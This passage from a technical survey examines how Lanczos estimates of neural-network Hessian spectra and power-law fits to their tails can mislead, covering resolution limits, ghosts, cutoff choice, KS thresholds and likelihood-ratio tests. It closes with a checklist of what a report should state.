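| Steps m | Network | Limit with no negative eigenvalues | Limit for a symmetric spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Language models with 70 and 120 billion parameters | λ₁/100 | λ₁/10 |
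| 128 | VGG11 | λ₁/16,000 | λ₁/128 |
| 1,200 | Language model with 150 million parameters | λ₁/1,440,000 | λ₁/1,200 |
| 2,048 | VGG11, on a logarithmic scale | λ₁/4,200,000 | λ₁/2,048 |

Ten Lanczos steps are too few to show a tail. Granziol lists the ten nodes that HessFormer produced for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters on a sample of Wikipedia text. Nine of them lie between −82,222 and 21,408, and their combined weight is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth, at 0.0145, represents the other 70 billion eigenvalues. Rounding errors grow with the largest eigenvalue and are about 0.01 here in single precision, so this node cannot be reliably distinguished from zero. The nodes closest to it are at −7,015 and 4,249. Their distances from zero are much closer to the limit for a symmetric spectrum, about 8,200, than to the 820 that the λ₁/m² rule would give.

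Granziol and Juarev also took ten steps on OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Ten steps are enough to measure the largest positive and negative curvatures, but too few to determine how the density falls between those extremes and zero. In some of Meterez and colleagues' runs, the tail began only around the 8,000th eigenvalue, an index roughly equal to the model's vocabulary size.

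By this rule, Papyan's 128 steps can resolve four decades of eigenvalues for a matrix without negative eigenvalues, but his smoothing blurs everything below about λ₁/400. For the power-law trend in the residual term R, he took 2,048 steps. The spectrum of R was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, so the limit is closer to λ₁/2,048, and the method could resolve a tail of up to three decades.

Meterez and colleagues' spectra of G span about six orders of magnitude. Their error bands are wider for the full Hessian, and they estimate that its negative eigenvalues effectively halve m. The reduction could be smaller or larger. A few isolated negative eigenvalues use up only a few steps each, but a negative tail as dense as the positive one would push the limit towards λ₁/m. Of the spectra in the table, those of G can best show a long tail.

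### Start vectors, ghosts and precision

A random start vector does not weight all eigenvectors equally, which causes error in the estimated number of eigenvalues in an interval. Chen and colleagues derive the exact distribution of this error. For an interval containing k eigenvalues, the typical relative error is about √(2/k), or 14% for 100 eigenvalues and 1.4% for 10,000. For a single eigenvalue it exceeds 100%. This matters little at the top of the spectrum, where the nodes converge to individual eigenvalues that researchers can count directly. Deep in the tail, each node represents thousands of eigenvalues.

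With 1,200 matrix-vector products, one can do a single run of 1,200 steps or ten runs of 120. The ten runs reduce the noise by a factor of about three, but they make the smallest resolvable eigenvalue a hundred times larger. Meterez and colleagues found that one random vector was enough and that the number of steps was always the limiting factor. Papyan also used a single vector for his networks.

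Rounding errors also produce duplicate eigenvalues. Once a node has converged to a large eigenvalue, the newest vectors drift back towards its eigenvector, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again. Numerical analysts call these duplicates ghosts. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol saw several ghosts after only 25 steps. He recommends fewer than 20 steps for anyone who cannot prevent them. Some ghosts can be identified by their weights. One suspicious node in his tests had a weight of about 10⁻²⁷, while a single eigenvalue of that model should have a weight of about 10⁻⁹.

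Re-orthogonalisation fixes this by keeping all the vectors q and subtracting from each new one its components along the old ones. Memory then grows in proportion to m, and the time for the subtractions in proportion to m². Ghorbani and colleagues ran 90 steps this way. On ten GPUs, the computation took about an hour for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and about three days for Inception V3, a classifier with 27 million parameters, on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

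Papyan skipped re-orthogonalisation and ran everything on one GPU. He found that the density still came out well apart from ghosts, which are repeated copies of eigenvalues already found. The copies share the weight of the original eigenvalue, so the total weight near it stays about right. But each copy wastes a step, so a run resolves less of the spectrum than its step count suggests, and this includes his 2,048-step run.

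Meterez and colleagues found that without re-orthogonalisation the recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the precision. They stored all 1,200 vectors for their language model, which has 168 million parameters including its embedding layers. The vectors took up about 750 GB across 16 GPUs. Each matrix-vector product covered 10 million tokens (pieces of text), so a run processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as were used to train the model. For a model with 120 billion parameters, 1,200 vectors would take up 576 terabytes, the memory of about 7,200 GPUs with 80 GB each.

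Storing the vectors in lower precision would save memory. Meterez and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy between double and single precision, but accuracy dropped with 16-bit storage. Granziol and Juarev found only minimal changes with a different 16-bit format, but they compared outliers and the overall shape of the spectrum, and coarse storage probably damages the deep tail first. Single precision also has a limit, because its relative rounding error is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, a level the λ₁/m² rule reaches at about 2,900 steps.

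### The data and the scale

The matrix that researchers measure depends on their data sample. A small sample lowers the maximum rank of G and spreads out its eigenvalues, as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. Meterez and colleagues compared spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens, using a version of G rescaled by the optimiser, and found no significant difference even deep in the tail. Granziol and Juarev made their sample for Pythia-160M thirty times larger, with little effect. In *HessFormer*, however, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had more outliers in its spectrum on larger samples of news text.

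The sample must also stay the same from step to step. Ghorbani and colleagues removed every source of randomness, including shuffling and dropout (randomly switching off units), because otherwise each step would multiply by a slightly different matrix.

Papyan often removes the top outliers first. For a problem with C classes, he finds the C largest eigenvalues by multiplying C vectors by the matrix 128 times, making the vectors perpendicular to one another each time. He then subtracts the part of the matrix that belongs to these eigenvalues and runs Lanczos on the rest. With ten classes, finding the outliers takes 1,280 extra products, ten times as many as the Lanczos run. This gives precise positions for the outliers and a shorter range for the remaining eigenvalues. In the invented matrix, removing the three outliers shortens the range from 80 to 10, so the Gaussians can be eight times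 narrower.

A Gaussian of fixed width suits a linear axis but not a power law, which spans many scales. For his logarithmic plots, Papyan takes the logarithm of each node's absolute value before smoothing, so that every Gaussian covers the same ratio of eigenvalues. Lanczos still runs on the original matrix, so the resolution limit does not change. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, he first adds a small constant such as 10⁻⁵, which leaves an artificial bump at that value. For the same R, he fitted a density exponent β of 2.7 with linear smoothing and 2.2 with logarithmic smoothing.

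### False gaps and false tails

Too few Lanczos steps can create false gaps in the estimated spectrum. In one of Papyan's logarithmic plots, the spectrum of G has an empty stretch between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which he attributes to insufficient steps. The two-step estimate for the invented matrix has a wider false gap, spanning nearly three decades between its nodes at 0.10 and 67.5, although 99 eigenvalues lie between 0.1 and 10. Gauss–Radau bands guard against this error because they stay wide wherever the nodes are too sparse to determine the eigenvalues' ranks.

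Conversely, smoothing can create a tail where there is none. Suppose a matrix has one outlier at 10 and a semicircular bulk that ends at 0.005. Papyan's rule for 128 steps gives σ = 0.027, over five times the radius of the bulk. The smoothed bulk is almost a pure Gaussian, and at 0.1, 20 times the true edge, its density is still about a thousandth of its peak. On logarithmic axes, a Gaussian has slope −(λ/σ)², which is −2 at 0.038 and −3 at 0.047, so a straight line fitted to that short stretch would give a plausible power-law exponent.

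The false tail is easy to detect if the plot extends far enough, because the slope is already −9 at 0.08. Changing σ is another test, because it moves the false tail but not a real one.

### Tests on known spectra

Researchers check their programs on matrices whose eigenvalues they can compute exactly. Papyan used one matrix with a Marchenko–Pastur bulk and three spikes, and another built from heavy-tailed random numbers, whose spectrum follows a power law. The estimates matched the exact eigenvalues in both cases, so his program could recover a tail and did not produce a false one. Both matrices had at most 2,000 rows, far fewer than VGG11's Hessian.

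Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on the Hessian of a network with 15,910 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The area between the exact smoothed density and the estimated one was 0.0012. With the same number of matrix-vector products, a method based on fixed Chebyshev polynomials produced artefacts that hid almost all the details of the spectrum. The densities were smoothed with σ = 0.003, so the test does not show how accurate the method is for eigenvalues much smaller than that.

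Meterez and colleagues checked the deep tail by running their procedure on two exact power laws and on spectra like those they had estimated for their language model. They compared the results eigenvalue by eigenvalue, and the relative error stayed small far down the spectrum. The test covers errors from the finite number of steps and the single random start vector, but not errors from the network itself, such as an unrepresentative sample of text.

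## Fitting the exponent

Different fitting methods applied to the same estimated spectrum can give exponents that differ by more than the quoted error. The simplest methods fit a straight line to a log-log plot. Maximum likelihood and the Hill estimator instead calculate the exponent from the eigenvalues above a cutoff.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Taking logarithms of p(λ) = Cλ^(−β) gives

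ln p = ln C − β ln λ

One can count eigenvalues in bins, plot the logarithm of the density against ln λ, and fit a line by least squares. The slope of the line is an estimate of −β. Least squares assumes that every point scatters around the line by about the same amount, but the logarithm of a small count scatters far more than the logarithm of a large one. Empty bins drop out of the fit because zero has no logarithm.

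Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from an exact power law with β = 2.5 and a lower cutoff of 1, and a straight-line fit to the log-log histogram gave β = 1.39. With bins 0.1 wide, the expected count per bin falls below one at about 19. Roughly 125 of the numbers lie beyond that point, scattered over thousands of bins, and almost every non-empty bin there holds exactly one. These bins make the plot flat in that region, which pulls the fitted slope towards zero.

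A rank plot needs no bins. Its line has slope −s, which gives β = 1 + 1/s. The plot is smoother than a histogram because each rank is a running total, so the noise partly averages out.

| Method | Estimate of β (true value 2.5) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through density, equal bins | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through density, logarithmic bins | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Line through rank plot | 2.487 | 0.0003 |
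| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

The rank fit came close, but it missed by about 40 times its stated error. The regression formula for that error assumes independent points, whereas neighbouring ranks count almost the same eigenvalues. Also, with 1,000 eigenvalues, ranks 101 to 1,000 contain 90% of the points but span only one of the three decades of rank, so the eigenvalues nearest the cutoff largely determine the slope.

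### Maximum likelihood and the Hill estimator

Maximum likelihood picks the β under which the observed eigenvalues are most probable. Above a cutoff λ_min, the power-law density with total probability 1 is

p(λ) = ((β − 1)/λ_min) (λ/λ_min)^(−β)

For n independent eigenvalues, the logarithm of their joint probability is

n ln(β − 1) − n ln λ_min − β Σ_i ln(λ_i/λ_min)

Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives n/(β − 1) = Σ_i ln(λ_i/λ_min), and so

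β̂ = 1 + n / Σ_i ln(λ_i/λ_min)

The average of ln(λ_i/λ_min) estimates 1/(β − 1), which is the rank exponent s. On average, β̂ is too high by about (β − 1)/(n − 1), or 0.02 for n = 50 eigenvalues and β = 2.

The formula assumes independent draws, an exact power law above a known cutoff, and no upper limit. Its result does not show whether these assumptions hold, because the eigenvalues enter only through their geometric mean. Any set with the same geometric mean, count and cutoff gives the same β̂. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) suggests calling the method "minimum unlikelihood estimation" for this reason.

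Deep in the tail, where one Lanczos node represents many eigenvalues, the same formula works approximately if each node above the cutoff counts in proportion to its weight. Any error in those weights affects the fitted exponent.

The Hill estimator, from 1975, does the same arithmetic with the cutoff at the next eigenvalue below the ones included:

H_k = (1/k) Σ_(i=1..k) ln(λ_i/λ_(k+1)), β̂ = 1 + 1/H_k

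Researchers usually calculate the Hill estimator, H_k, for many values of k, the number of largest eigenvalues included, and plot the results. A power-law tail should produce a long flat stretch. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, attribute the error to variance and bias. The variance of H_k is about s²/k, where s is the value being estimated, so including more eigenvalues reduces the noise. The bias, whose size is unknown in real applications, depends on how quickly the true distribution approaches a power law, and it usually grows as the fit includes eigenvalues closer to the bulk.

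Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, estimated the exponent by averaging the local slope over a sliding window of eigenvalues. For the image classifier VGG19, the estimate of β rose from about 2 at intermediate eigenvalues to about 3 at the largest, a change that a single fitted exponent would have hidden.

Adding a constant to every eigenvalue also changes both estimates. This happens to the Hessian when the penalty (c/2)‖θ‖², a common way to keep weights small, is added to the loss, because it raises every eigenvalue by c. The invented matrix has 99 tail eigenvalues, λ_k = 10/k. With a cutoff of 0.1, maximum likelihood gives β̂ = 2.02, close to the true value of 2. If we add 0.1 to every eigenvalue and to the cutoff, it gives 2.49.

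### Choosing the cutoff

The invented matrix also shows how much the cutoff matters. Suppose again that its bulk is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1.

| Cutoff | Eigenvalues above it | β̂ from all of them | β̂ without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 551 | 2.53 | 2.62 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 1.78 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.60 | 2.14 |

A cutoff of 0.05 includes 449 eigenvalues from the bulk, which make the tail look too steep. A higher cutoff excludes them but leaves fewer eigenvalues, so the outliers affect the fit more. Three outliers among 102 eigenvalues lower β̂ by 0.14, and three among 12 lower it by 0.54.

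Clauset and colleagues choose the cutoff by an automatic search:

1. Take each observed value in turn as a candidate for λ_min.
2. Fit β by maximum likelihood to the values above it.
3. Find the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of those values and that of the fitted power law. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest distance.

If the cutoff is too low, the gap is large because the data do not follow the model. If it is too high, the gap grows because a smaller sample fluctuates more. In tests on data that followed a power law above a known point and an exponential below it, the search worked well with about 1,000 or more values in the power-law part. β̂ moved away from the correct value quickly as the assumed cutoff fell below the true one, but only slowly as it rose above.

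Belzile and Davison, who review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold, report that the search tends to give cutoffs above the optimum and exponents with a larger error than a well-tuned Hill estimate. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, object that the full procedure can reject a power law even for data simulated from one. The smallest distance may also be a poor guide to outliers, because most values lie near the cutoff and the distance mainly reflects the fit there. Three outliers among 102 eigenvalues can shift the cumulative curve by at most 3%.

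Xie and colleagues fixed the number of eigenvalues to fit, K, and set the cutoff at the K-th largest instead of searching for one. K was 1,000 for LeNet, a small image classifier, and 50 for the larger ResNet18. This method is simple and makes runs on one network comparable, but the cutoff may not fall where the power law begins. The sum in their formula also starts at the largest eigenvalue, so it includes the outliers. About ten outliers have little effect on a fit to 1,000 eigenvalues, but if ResNet18 has as many, they make up a fifth of the eigenvalues in its fit.

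### What the standard error measures

The curvature of the likelihood at its maximum gives a standard error for β̂:

σ = (β̂ − 1)/√n

Xie and colleagues report β = 1.991 ± 0.031 for LeNet trained on handwritten digits. With n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.991/31.6 = 0.031, so their error bar is this standard error. For one ResNet18 they report β = 2.146 ± 0.162, where the error bar is 1.146/√50, the standard error for n = 50. The range within two standard errors is 1.82 to 2.47 for β, or 0.68 to 1.22 for the rank exponent s, so fifty eigenvalues are too few to tell s = 1 from s = 0.7.

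The formula measures how much β̂ would vary across repeated samples of n independent values from an exact power law. Eigenvalues are not independent draws, since those of a random matrix repel one another and so are spaced more evenly. For independent draws, the number of values in an interval that holds 1,000 on average fluctuates by about √1,000, or 32. Thamm and colleagues found that in trained weight matrices the variance of such counts grows only logarithmically, as it does in random matrices. If their formula held for intervals of 1,000 eigenvalues, the fluctuation would be about 1.4, so ±0.031 may be far too wide.

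However, the standard error understates the total uncertainty because it leaves out the choice of cutoff, errors in the Lanczos estimate, the sample of data and the differences between training runs. Xie and colleagues' β̂ for this network and dataset ranged from 1.83 to 1.99, a spread of five standard errors, when only the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) changed.

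Clauset and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the cutoff with a bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the original values and repeats the whole search on each. For the sizes of forest fires, they found a cutoff of 6,324 ± 3,487 acres and a β of 2.2 ± 0.3. A bootstrap of eigenvalues would again treat them as independent. Training the network several times and refitting each time would give a more meaningful error estimate, but would take much more computation.

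### One matrix, two exponents

Papyan's two exponents for VGG11's residual term R come from straight-line fits with slopes of −2.7 (linear smoothing) and −2.2 (logarithmic smoothing). Each line accounts for 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the density (R² = 0.99).

The gap of 0.5 between the two exponents is real, because both slopes are for the density per unit of λ and equal −β. Papyan estimates the density on a logarithmic scale, but his formula includes a factor 1/|λ| that converts it back to a density per unit of λ. Without that factor, he would be estimating λp(λ), whose slope is −(β − 1), and his −2.2 would mean β = 3.2. Eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 58 between the hundredth and the hundred-thousandth if β = 2.7, and by a factor of about 320 if β = 2.2.

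Part of the gap may come from the smoothing. A Gaussian of fixed width σ moves eigenvalues from the denser side of each point to the sparser side, which raises the density most near zero and steepens the slope. A true β of 2.2 looks like about 2.6 at λ = 5σ and 2.3 at 10σ. The direction matches Papyan's results, but he also took far fewer Lanczos steps for linear densities than for logarithmic ones and fitted each line to only part of the spectrum, so his results cannot separate these causes. The logarithmic estimate is probably better, because it has more steps and its smoothing suits a power law.

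A high R² does not establish a power law either. Clauset and colleagues point out that other distributions, such as the log-normal, can also produce a high R². On logarithmic axes, a log-normal density is a parabola. If its slope steepens steadily from −1.5 to −3.4 over the fitted range, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on the curve still has R² = 0.99.

### Tails that bend downwards

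A real matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so its tail must stop somewhere. One common model multiplies the power law by an exponential:

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−β) e^(−λ/λ_c)

The density is nearly a pure power law well below the scale λ_c, where the exponential is close to 1. Its slope on logarithmic axes is −(β + λ/λ_c), which is steeper than the power law's slope of −β by 0.1 at λ_c/10, by 1 at λ_c, and by 10 at 10λ_c, where almost no eigenvalues remain.

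A pure power law fitted to such data gives a β̂ that is too high, because the largest eigenvalues are missing and the average of ln(λ_i/λ_min) is too small. For a true β of 2 and a large sample, maximum likelihood gives the following:

| λ_c divided by the cutoff | β̂ from a pure power-law fit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 2.44 |

With 1,000 eigenvalues the standard error is about 0.03, so even a truncation at λ_c = 100 λ_min produces a bias three times the standard error. Raising the cutoff λ_min makes this bias worse because it brings λ_min closer to λ_c. Contamination from a bulk like that of the invented matrix also pushes β̂ up, but raising the cutoff reduces that bias. Plotting β̂ against the cutoff can therefore help distinguish truncation from contamination.

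Researchers can avoid the bias by fitting β and λ_c together. The likelihood then has no closed-form maximum, because the density's normalizing constant is λ_c^(β−1)/Γ(1 − β, λ_min/λ_c), where Γ is the incomplete gamma function, so the best pair has to be found numerically. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (2007) describes another approach, which restricts the fit to a window with both a lower and an upper limit. Inside a finite window, β can be 1 or less, so this approach requires a different formula from the one above, which always returns a β̂ greater than 1.

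Thamm and colleagues saw the tail in VGG19 steepen from β of about 2 to about 3 at the largest eigenvalues. Either a truncated power law or a log-normal tail would produce this steepening.

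## Testing whether the tail is a power law

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any set of eigenvalues, even if they don't follow a power law. Testing for a power law also requires measuring how well it fits and checking whether another distribution fits better.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Clauset and colleagues drew 100 numbers from each of three distributions, a power law with β = 2.5, a log-normal and an exponential, all with a lower cutoff of 15. All three cumulative curves looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and the exponential sample typically spans less than a factor of four. Its values lie on average 8 above the cutoff, so the largest of 100 is typically around 55.

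A high R² adds little evidence for a power law, as the log-normal example in the previous section showed. If the density falls by several powers of ten, the total variation is so large that a systematic bend barely lowers R².

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

A fitted power law predicts that the fraction of tail eigenvalues at or below λ is

F(λ) = 1 − (λ/λ_min)^(−(β̂−1))

Let S(λ) be the fraction actually observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance from the cutoff search is then

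D = max |S(λ) − F(λ)|

With 1,000 eigenvalues, D = 0.02 means that the fitted curve miscounts by 20 eigenvalues at its worst point.

Data drawn from an exact power law also have a positive D, because of chance. The p-value is the probability that true power-law data would fit at least as badly as the observed data. Clauset and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. Fit the cutoff and the exponent to the data, and record D.
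2. Build a synthetic dataset of the same size. Draw each value either from the fitted power law or, with probability equal to the share of the data below the cutoff, at random from the observed values there.
3. Fit a new cutoff and exponent to the synthetic data, and measure D against that new fit.
4. Repeat about 2,500 times. The p-value is the share of synthetic distances larger than the observed one.

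Step 3 is essential because fitting shrinks D, so the synthetic distances are comparable with the observed one only if they come from the same fitting procedure. Estimating the p-value to an accuracy of ε takes about 1/(4ε²) synthetic datasets, which is 2,500 for ε = 0.01.

They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A larger p does not confirm the power law, and with few data points it means very little. In their simulations, samples of 100 or fewer points from log-normal and exponential distributions also passed the test on average.

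*Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) objects that the procedure does not extend to power laws with an upper limit, and that many authors who say they follow it run only the maximum-likelihood fit.

### Comparing rival distributions

The usual rivals also decline slowly, but their slopes on logarithmic axes change with λ.

| Distribution | Density, up to a constant | Slope on logarithmic axes |
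|---|---|---|
| Power law | λ^(−β) | −β |
| Truncated power law | λ^(−β) e^(−λ/λ_c) | −β − λ/λ_c |
| Log-normal | (1/λ) exp(−(ln λ − μ)²/2σ²) | −1 − (ln λ − μ)/σ² |
| Stretched exponential | λ^(b−1) exp(−aλ^b) | b − 1 − abλ^b |

A likelihood-ratio test fits the power law and one rival to the same eigenvalues above the same cutoff, then adds up the differences in log-probability:

LR = Σ_i [ln p_power(λ_i) − ln p_rival(λ_i)]

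A positive LR favours the power law. Since chance can flip the sign of a small LR, the test divides it by √n times the standard deviation of the individual log-likelihood differences. If the result lies between −1.64 and 1.64, neither distribution fits significantly better at the 10% level. Clauset and colleagues found that using the sign alone often misclassified simulated samples of moderate size. Also requiring significance at the 5% level cut the errors to a few per thousand.

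The truncated power law needs a different threshold because it includes the pure power law as the case of infinite λ_c, so it always fits at least as well. At the 10% level, it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.35 to count as a better fit.

The two tests can disagree. For the intensities of solar flares, the power law had a p-value of 1.00, yet the truncated law fit clearly better, raising the log-likelihood by 4.52. For the net worth of the richest Americans, the power law's p-value was 0.00, but none of the alternatives fit significantly better.

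Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets that other researchers had described as power laws, and 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test. They rated the fit "good", meaning that no alternative distribution was plausible, only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. The log-normal was the hardest alternative to rule out, and they thought that only an extremely large sample could distinguish it from a power law. Hodgkinson and colleagues warn of the same ambiguity in deep learning, and note that truncated power laws can describe the spectra of weight matrices better.

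### The threshold in a published Hessian test

Xie and colleagues tested the Hessian spectra of small image classifiers by comparing the KS distance D with a standard critical value instead of running simulations. For their 1,000 largest eigenvalues and a 5% significance level, the critical value is 1.36/√1,000 = 0.043.

That value is correct only if the distribution is fixed before anyone looks at the data, but Xie and colleagues estimated β from the same eigenvalues. Evans, Drew and Leemis (2008) explain in *The Distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramer–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Test Statistics* that after such a fit, the distribution of D depends on which family of curves was fitted. Goldstein, Morris and Yen warn in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, which Xie and colleagues cite for the test, that the test then rejects too rarely if it uses the standard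 table.

The right threshold comes from the exponential distribution. If λ follows a power law above λ_min, then y = ln(λ/λ_min) exceeds t with probability e^(−(β−1)t), so y is exponential with mean 1/(β − 1). Taking logarithms leaves the order of the eigenvalues unchanged, and therefore D as well. Testing a power law with a fitted exponent is thus the same as testing an exponential with a fitted mean. Hubert Lilliefors published a table for that case in 1969. Stephens (1972), in *EDF Statistics for Goodness-of-Fit*, gives a formula for any sample size, which rejects at the 5% level if

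(D − 0.2/n)(√n + 0.26 + 0.5/√n) > 1.094

At the 10% level, 0.990 replaces 1.094.

| Eigenvalues n | 5% threshold, nothing fitted | 5% threshold, exponent fitted | 10% threshold, exponent fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.152 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.0430 | 0.0345 | 0.0312 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0109 | 0.0099 |

These thresholds apply when the cutoff is fixed in advance, as when Xie and colleagues chose the 1,000th eigenvalue. Searching for the cutoff that minimises D would lower them. Goldstein and colleagues give an even lower threshold of 0.0216 for 1,000 data points, but their table is for whole-number data, in which many values coincide. Perktold's *Source code for statsmodels.stats._lilliefors* (2011) includes a Python function for the exponential test, which takes ln(λ/λ_min) as input when testing eigenvalues.

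The correction changes some of the test results. For LeNet trained on CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes), D was 0.0315, which passes at the 5% level but narrowly fails at the 10% level that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Six other spectra of 1,000 eigenvalues that Xie and colleagues list as power laws have D between 0.0347 and 0.0411, and fail at 5%. The spectrum of one of the larger ResNet18 networks, with 50 eigenvalues and D = 0.168, also fails.

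Most of the verdicts do not change. LeNet trained on handwritten digits with the default settings had a distance of D = 0.009, while untrained LeNets had distances between 0.066 and 0.097, which fail under either threshold. A yes-or-no verdict hides how the fit worsened as the images became harder to classify, with D rising from 0.009 for digits to 0.013 for clothing, 0.028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0315 for CIFAR-100.

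Xie and colleagues also state the decision rule backwards. In both the main text and the appendix, they write that a distance above the critical value supports the power law, when it counts against it. They apply the rule correctly in their tables, marking large distances "No" and small ones "Yes". They also describe passing the test as evidence for a power law, although passing only means that the test detected no significant misfit.

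A truncated power law can pass too. For 1,000 eigenvalues placed at evenly spaced quantiles of a truncated law with β = 2 and λ_c = 10 λ_min, a pure power-law fit gives β̂ = 2.44 and a D of about 0.034, which is well under 0.043 but close to the corrected threshold. A likelihood-ratio test would easily detect the difference, because the truncated law raises the log-likelihood by about 13. With λ_c = 100 λ_min, D is only 0.015, but the log-likelihood still rises by about 4.4.

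The KS distance misses truncation, as it misses outliers, because the largest eigenvalues are too small a share of the tail to move the cumulative curve much. Xie and colleagues' tables contain no likelihood ratios, so their results do not exclude a truncated power law or a log-normal.

### Eigenvalues are not independent draws

The thresholds and p-values above assume independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another. Compared with independent draws, this repulsion makes crowded stretches of the spectrum rarer and keeps the observed cumulative curve closer to its expected shape.

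Xie and colleagues' distances show signs of this. Fitting a power law to 1,000 independent draws from a true power law typically gives a D of about 0.02, according to an approximation in Stephens. Xie and colleagues trained LeNet on handwritten digits with 11 different optimisers, and every distance was below 0.017. Nine of the 11 were 0.0105 or less, and independent draws would give a distance that small only about 2% of the time. Repulsion is a likely cause, although a Lanczos estimate that smooths out irregularities would also make the distances smaller.

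The test's threshold is too lenient if chance gaps are smaller than the test assumes. If counts of Hessian eigenvalues fluctuate as little as those in Thamm and colleagues' weight matrices, by about 1.4 for an interval of 1,000 eigenvalues, chance gaps should be only a few eigenvalues. The CIFAR-100 gap of 31 or 32 would then be a real departure from a power law, and the gap of nine for handwritten digits might be one too. Passing the standard test would show only that the power law is a fair approximation.

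Repulsion also makes the usual error bars too wide. The sum of ln(λ_i/λ_min) in the maximum-likelihood formula equals the area under the curve of the number of eigenvalues above λ, plotted against ln λ. For 1,000 eigenvalues with s = 1, this curve spans about 6.9 units of ln λ. If the count differed from its expected value by 1.4 in the same direction along the whole curve, the sum would change by about 10. By this rough calculation, β̂ would change by about 0.01, compared with the usual standard error of 0.031.

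The strength of the repulsion between eigenvalues in a heavy-tailed matrix is uncertain. In the random matrix model that Hodgkinson and colleagues propose, a single parameter controls both the repulsion and the tail, and a heavier tail means weaker repulsion. The eigenvalues of a trained network's matrices may therefore repel each other less than those of a classical random matrix, without being independent.

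Clauset and colleagues' simulation does not solve this problem, because its synthetic values are also independent. A better null model would be a set of random matrices built to have power-law spectra and analysed with the same Lanczos settings, cutoff and fit as the network. The spread of D across those matrices would include both the repulsion and the estimation error. The result would still depend on how the matrices were built, so more than one construction would be worth trying.

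### How much of the spectrum the fit covers

A tail that follows λ_k ∝ k^(−s) from rank k₁ to rank k₂ spans a factor of (k₂/k₁)^s in λ. The same range of ranks can therefore be strong or weak evidence for a power law, depending on s.

| Fit | Ranks | s | Factor by which λ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1 to 1,000 | 1.01 | about 1,060 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 50 | 0.87 | about 30 |
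| Language model, Gauss–Newton term | 10^5 to 10^7 | 0.96 | about 83 |
| Language model, full Hessian | 10^5 to 10^7 | 0.65 | about 20 |

The last two rows come from the language model of Meterez and colleagues. They found that the tails matched across batch sizes, with and without the optimiser's rescaling, most clearly for the Gauss–Newton term. Almost ten million eigenvalues lie between ranks 10^5 and 10^7, so random scatter is negligible, but for the full Hessian these eigenvalues span only 1.3 decades of λ.

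A bend can be hard to see over so short a range. If the rank exponent drifted steadily from 0.58 to 0.72 over these ranks, the eigenvalues would still fall by a factor of 20, and the rank plot would stay within about 8% of the straight line joining its ends. That deviation is less than 1% of the height of an axis covering six decades. Yet the density exponent β would vary from about 2.7 at the largest of these eigenvalues to 2.4 at the smallest.

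A longer range makes such a bend much easier to see, because the departure from a straight line on logarithmic axes grows with the square of the range. If the same drift continued over four decades of rank instead of two, the maximum departure would be about 38%. Extending the fitted range is therefore more useful than adding more eigenvalues within the same range, but only down to the eigenvalues that Lanczos can resolve.

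The fitted range also affects the exponent. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares published fits by Newman and by Clauset and colleagues for the 11 phenomena that both covered. Some of the exponents disagreed, partly because the researchers chose different ranges. The paper recommends the spread between fits as a more realistic estimate of the error than the standard error of one fit.

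Finding many eigenvalues well beyond a classical law's edge is enough to show that the law fails, whether those eigenvalues follow a power law or a log-normal. Theories that derive training speed or scaling laws from a power-law exponent need stronger evidence of a power law, because distributions that agree over the measured range can differ enormously outside it.

### What a report should state

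A report of a power-law tail should include:

- the matrix (the full Hessian, G or R), the data sample, and whether the fit covers only positive eigenvalues
- the number of Lanczos steps, the smoothing, and the smallest eigenvalue the estimate can resolve
- the cutoff and how the researchers chose it, the number of eigenvalues above it, the factor in λ they span, and whether the fit includes the outliers
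- the exponent, labelled as β or s, with its spread across cutoffs and training runs
- the KS distance, with a threshold or simulation that allows for the fitted exponent and, if possible, for repulsion
- likelihood ratios against at least the truncated power law and the log-normal
- the same analysis of an untrained network and of a matrix whose spectrum is known

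## Power-law tails reported in the Hessian

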